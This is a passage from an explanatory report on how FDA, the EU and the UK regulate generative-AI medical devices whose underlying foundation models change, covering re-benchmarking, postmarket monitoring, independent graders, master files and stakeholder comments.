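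After a change, the maker might have to *re-benchmark* the device by testing the same capabilities again and comparing the results with the original results. This is close to the regression testing described earlier, and leaked answers can make it unreliable in the same way. FDA names this kind of contamination as a weakness of public benchmarks.

FDA hasn't decided how much oversight each change should require. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from having the maker record the change in its quality system to having FDA authorise it before it takes effect, and they include PCCPs.

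In Question 24, FDA asks how device makers should detect changes that the foundation model's developer makes and judge whether they affect safety. According to Covington, FDA mentions contracts and technical controls. A contract can require notice of a planned change, but not of a fault that the provider hasn't noticed, such as Anthropic's routing errors in 2025. Sentinel prompts, a technical control, can catch some of those faults, but only after the changed model has begun to answer patients.

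### Less evidence before release, more monitoring afterwards

FDA also suggests it might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if its maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift.

Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study done months before release measures one version of a model on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can find failures that nobody predicted. The trade would also lower costs for the companies that Innolitics advises, but the point about versions is a good one, because a long and expensive study soon goes out of date if the model will be retired within a year or two.

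The disadvantage is that monitoring finds dangers only after patients have been exposed to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app advises 10,000 patients a month and gives dangerous advice to 0.5% of them. A test on 3,000 cases before release would almost certainly reveal at least one such failure. A test on 300 would have a 22% chance of revealing none. If the developer then released the app and clinicians reviewed 500 conversations a month, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one failure in the first month. By the end of that month, about 50 patients would have received dangerous advice.

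Frequent model changes make the trade less attractive. A year of monitoring produces good evidence about one backend, but much of it no longer applies once that backend is replaced. The next backend would start with only its re-benchmarking results, so patients would face greater uncertainty for a time after every switch. If FDA accepts lighter evidence at the outset, it would make sense to require much heavier sampling in the weeks after each change.

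The FDA may not accept it. Lenz points out that existing guidance already lets some devices reach the market with questions still to be answered by later data, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

### Independent graders

FDA suggests that experts who grade a device's answers should be independent of both the device maker and the developer of its foundation model. Innolitics reports that this expectation "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM", so a language model could in principle do the grading. Innolitics believes the maker would also have to validate the grading model against a sample graded by people.

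CARE's tests with GPT-5 as the summariser would not meet this standard, because GPT-5 also supplied the reference labels.

Keeping the judge independent of the backend becomes harder over several updates. If a maker uses an OpenAI backend and a Google judge, and later moves to a Google backend, it must also replace the judge, and do so before it changes the backend if the results are to be comparable. Choosing a judge from a developer whose models the maker is unlikely to use, and whose weights it can keep, would avoid most of this problem.

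### Master files for foundation models

A device maker can't easily assess a model whose developer keeps the details secret. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, lists this among the risks that FDA describes. FDA suggests a voluntary *Foundation Model Device Master File* as a remedy. The model's developer would send confidential information to FDA, and device makers could refer to it in their submissions with the developer's permission. FDA already runs a master file programme for devices, and drug companies have long used similar files for ingredients they buy from other firms.

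The file might describe the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures in healthcare, results for different patient groups and built-in safeguards. It could also contain commitments to give notice of updates. It wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

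For model changes, the notification commitments are probably the most valuable part. Developers' public terms mainly cover retirement. A master file could also cover changes to filters, serving software and routing, which a device maker is least likely to hear about. The weakness is confidentiality, because if FDA can read about a model's failures in healthcare but the device maker can't, the maker can't design tests around them. Notice of updates would have to go directly to the maker to be of much use.

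FDA recognises that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information, and Question 25 is about what would make master files worthwhile for them. A developer would have to reveal trade secrets and limit its freedom to change its systems, for customers who may provide a small share of its revenue. Innolitics thinks a master file could help a developer stand out, because device makers would prefer a model that is easier to get through review. That may persuade developers that want to grow in healthcare. To persuade the others, device makers would have to use their buying power, or FDA would have to make the file a condition of some easier route to market, in which case submitting one would no longer be entirely voluntary.

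### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of the main disagreements is over who should be responsible for proving that a device is safe.

Groups that represent doctors and other providers want technology companies to be responsible for a device's safety and performance because, they argue, the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They are largely right when the backend changes, as is the AMA in its similar argument about liability. But "the developer" can mean the company that sells the device or the one that trained the model beneath it. If only the device maker is responsible, it may have to answer for changes it could neither see nor prevent.

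ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth companies and providers, also wants manufacturers to be accountable and supports PCCPs. It argues that FDA should compare a device with the care patients would get without it (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). In a rural area, that may be a wait of several months or no care at all.

This is a reasonable test for letting a new product onto the market, but a poor one for approving an update. A triage app might recognise 95% of emergencies, its new version 88%, and a typical doctor 80%. The new version would be better than the doctor, and much better than no care, but it would miss more than twice as many emergencies as the app patients already have. Innolitics reports that FDA is considering a panel of clinicians or a median clinician as the standard for some outputs. For updates, FDA would need to add the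 existing version as a standard.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) draws on the views of device makers, health systems and foundation model providers. The Chamber supports the risk grid but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise place the same product in different parts of it. It also warns that sharp boundaries between categories might lead makers to design products around the boundaries rather than the risk.

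The Chamber would rather test specific tasks than a device's general "competency", a word it thinks could suggest human-like ability. Specific tests would also be more useful when the model changes, because a maker can repeat a test of whether the device recognises a stroke and see if the result got worse, whereas a single competency score could rise even as stroke recognition fell. However, narrow tests can miss failures between tasks, so the maker would still need to test a random sample of complete cases.

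The Coalition for Health AI opposes any weakening of review before release. The headline of its comment, which Targeted News Service published on 2 November, calls for both rigorous premarket review and stronger surveillance afterwards.

When FDA asked in an earlier consultation how to monitor AI devices in real use, device companies wanted it to use existing rules instead of adding requirements, while patients wanted stronger reporting, according to MedTech Dive. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports the industry group AdvaMed's argument that FDA already had sufficient powers and the American College of Radiology's reply that the agency's pathways needed updating.

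The strongest reason for caution about new rules comes from CTA, a technology trade group, which warned in an earlier letter that rules designed for physical devices could delay rapid safety updates. If a new model fixes a dangerous error, patients remain exposed to that error during a three-month review. But the new model may also introduce different errors, and existing rules do little about a backend that changes without the maker's knowledge. A short emergency route for fixes, followed by full tests within a fixed time, would address CTA's concern better than exempting model updates altogether.

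### The European Union

EU device law, which already applies, has no general exclusion for software that advises professionals, so some tools that fall outside FDA's rules are devices in Europe. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a class that requires assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks devices before they go on sale. The discharge tool's checker might well count as a device, although software that only stores or transmits records doesn't.

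A maker must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices that system covers. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must also approve changes that could affect safety or performance. A separate term, "significant change", applies to older devices still sold under transitional rules, which lose that status if their design or purpose changes significantly. EU guidance treats a changed algorithm as significant. Few products built on language models are old enough to be affected, but an older chatbot with scripted answers could lose its status if it added a generative feature, a change made to the chatbot Tessa in the United States.

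The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for "high-risk" systems. The MDCG (2025), the group that coordinates device rules among EU countries, explains in its guidance that medical AI is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and also needs assessment by a notified body.

Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee or plan for and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. Those requirements include accuracy and robustness, so an unplanned change of the underlying model would often qualify.

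A planned change might not require a new assessment. The Act explicitly exempts changes that a provider has set out in advance for a system that keeps learning after its release. Replacing one fixed model with another isn't learning in the ordinary sense, so it is unclear whether that exemption would apply. A maker could rely on the wider definition and argue that its first assessment had foreseen the replacement. As with a PCCP, it would then have to show that the assessment covered a model that didn't exist at the time.

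These high-risk duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July, moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products such as medical devices and replaces a deadline in August 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the group of products to which the duties apply directly.

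The Act largely exempts systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A product built on a rented model may not stay exempt for long, because that model will be retired and replacing it could bring the product fully under the Act.

The Act already does some of what FDA hopes to achieve with master files. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on them documentation about the models' capabilities and limits, and keep it up to date. But the requirement doesn't guarantee advance warning of each update, so a European device maker still needs that in its contract.

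### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Great Britain still uses device regulations from 2002, based on older European law, while Northern Ireland follows current EU device rules. Under the 2002 regulations, much medical software falls into the lowest class, where the maker declares that its own product complies. After changing the backend, the maker must make sure this declaration is still true, but no outside body checks its tests beforehand. Makers of higher-class devices must involve an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, in substantial changes.

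In October 2023, the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada published joint principles for PCCPs. Under these principles, a plan should be focused, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users, and designed for the product's whole life. The principles aren't binding and don't exempt a British manufacturer from any existing duty. They also leave open the hardest question about language models, which is how a focused plan can keep changes within clear bounds when a future backend has few.

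The discharge tool may be regulated differently in England than in the United States. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI tools that write up consultations, generative summarising is likely to make a product a medical device, which suppliers should register in at least the lowest class. If the same reasoning applies to discharge summaries, the vendor would have to reassess the tool as a device whenever it changed the model, as well as update the safety case that NHS standards require. In the lowest class, though, the vendor would still assess its own tool, so an English hospital would have as much reason as an American one to ask for the results.
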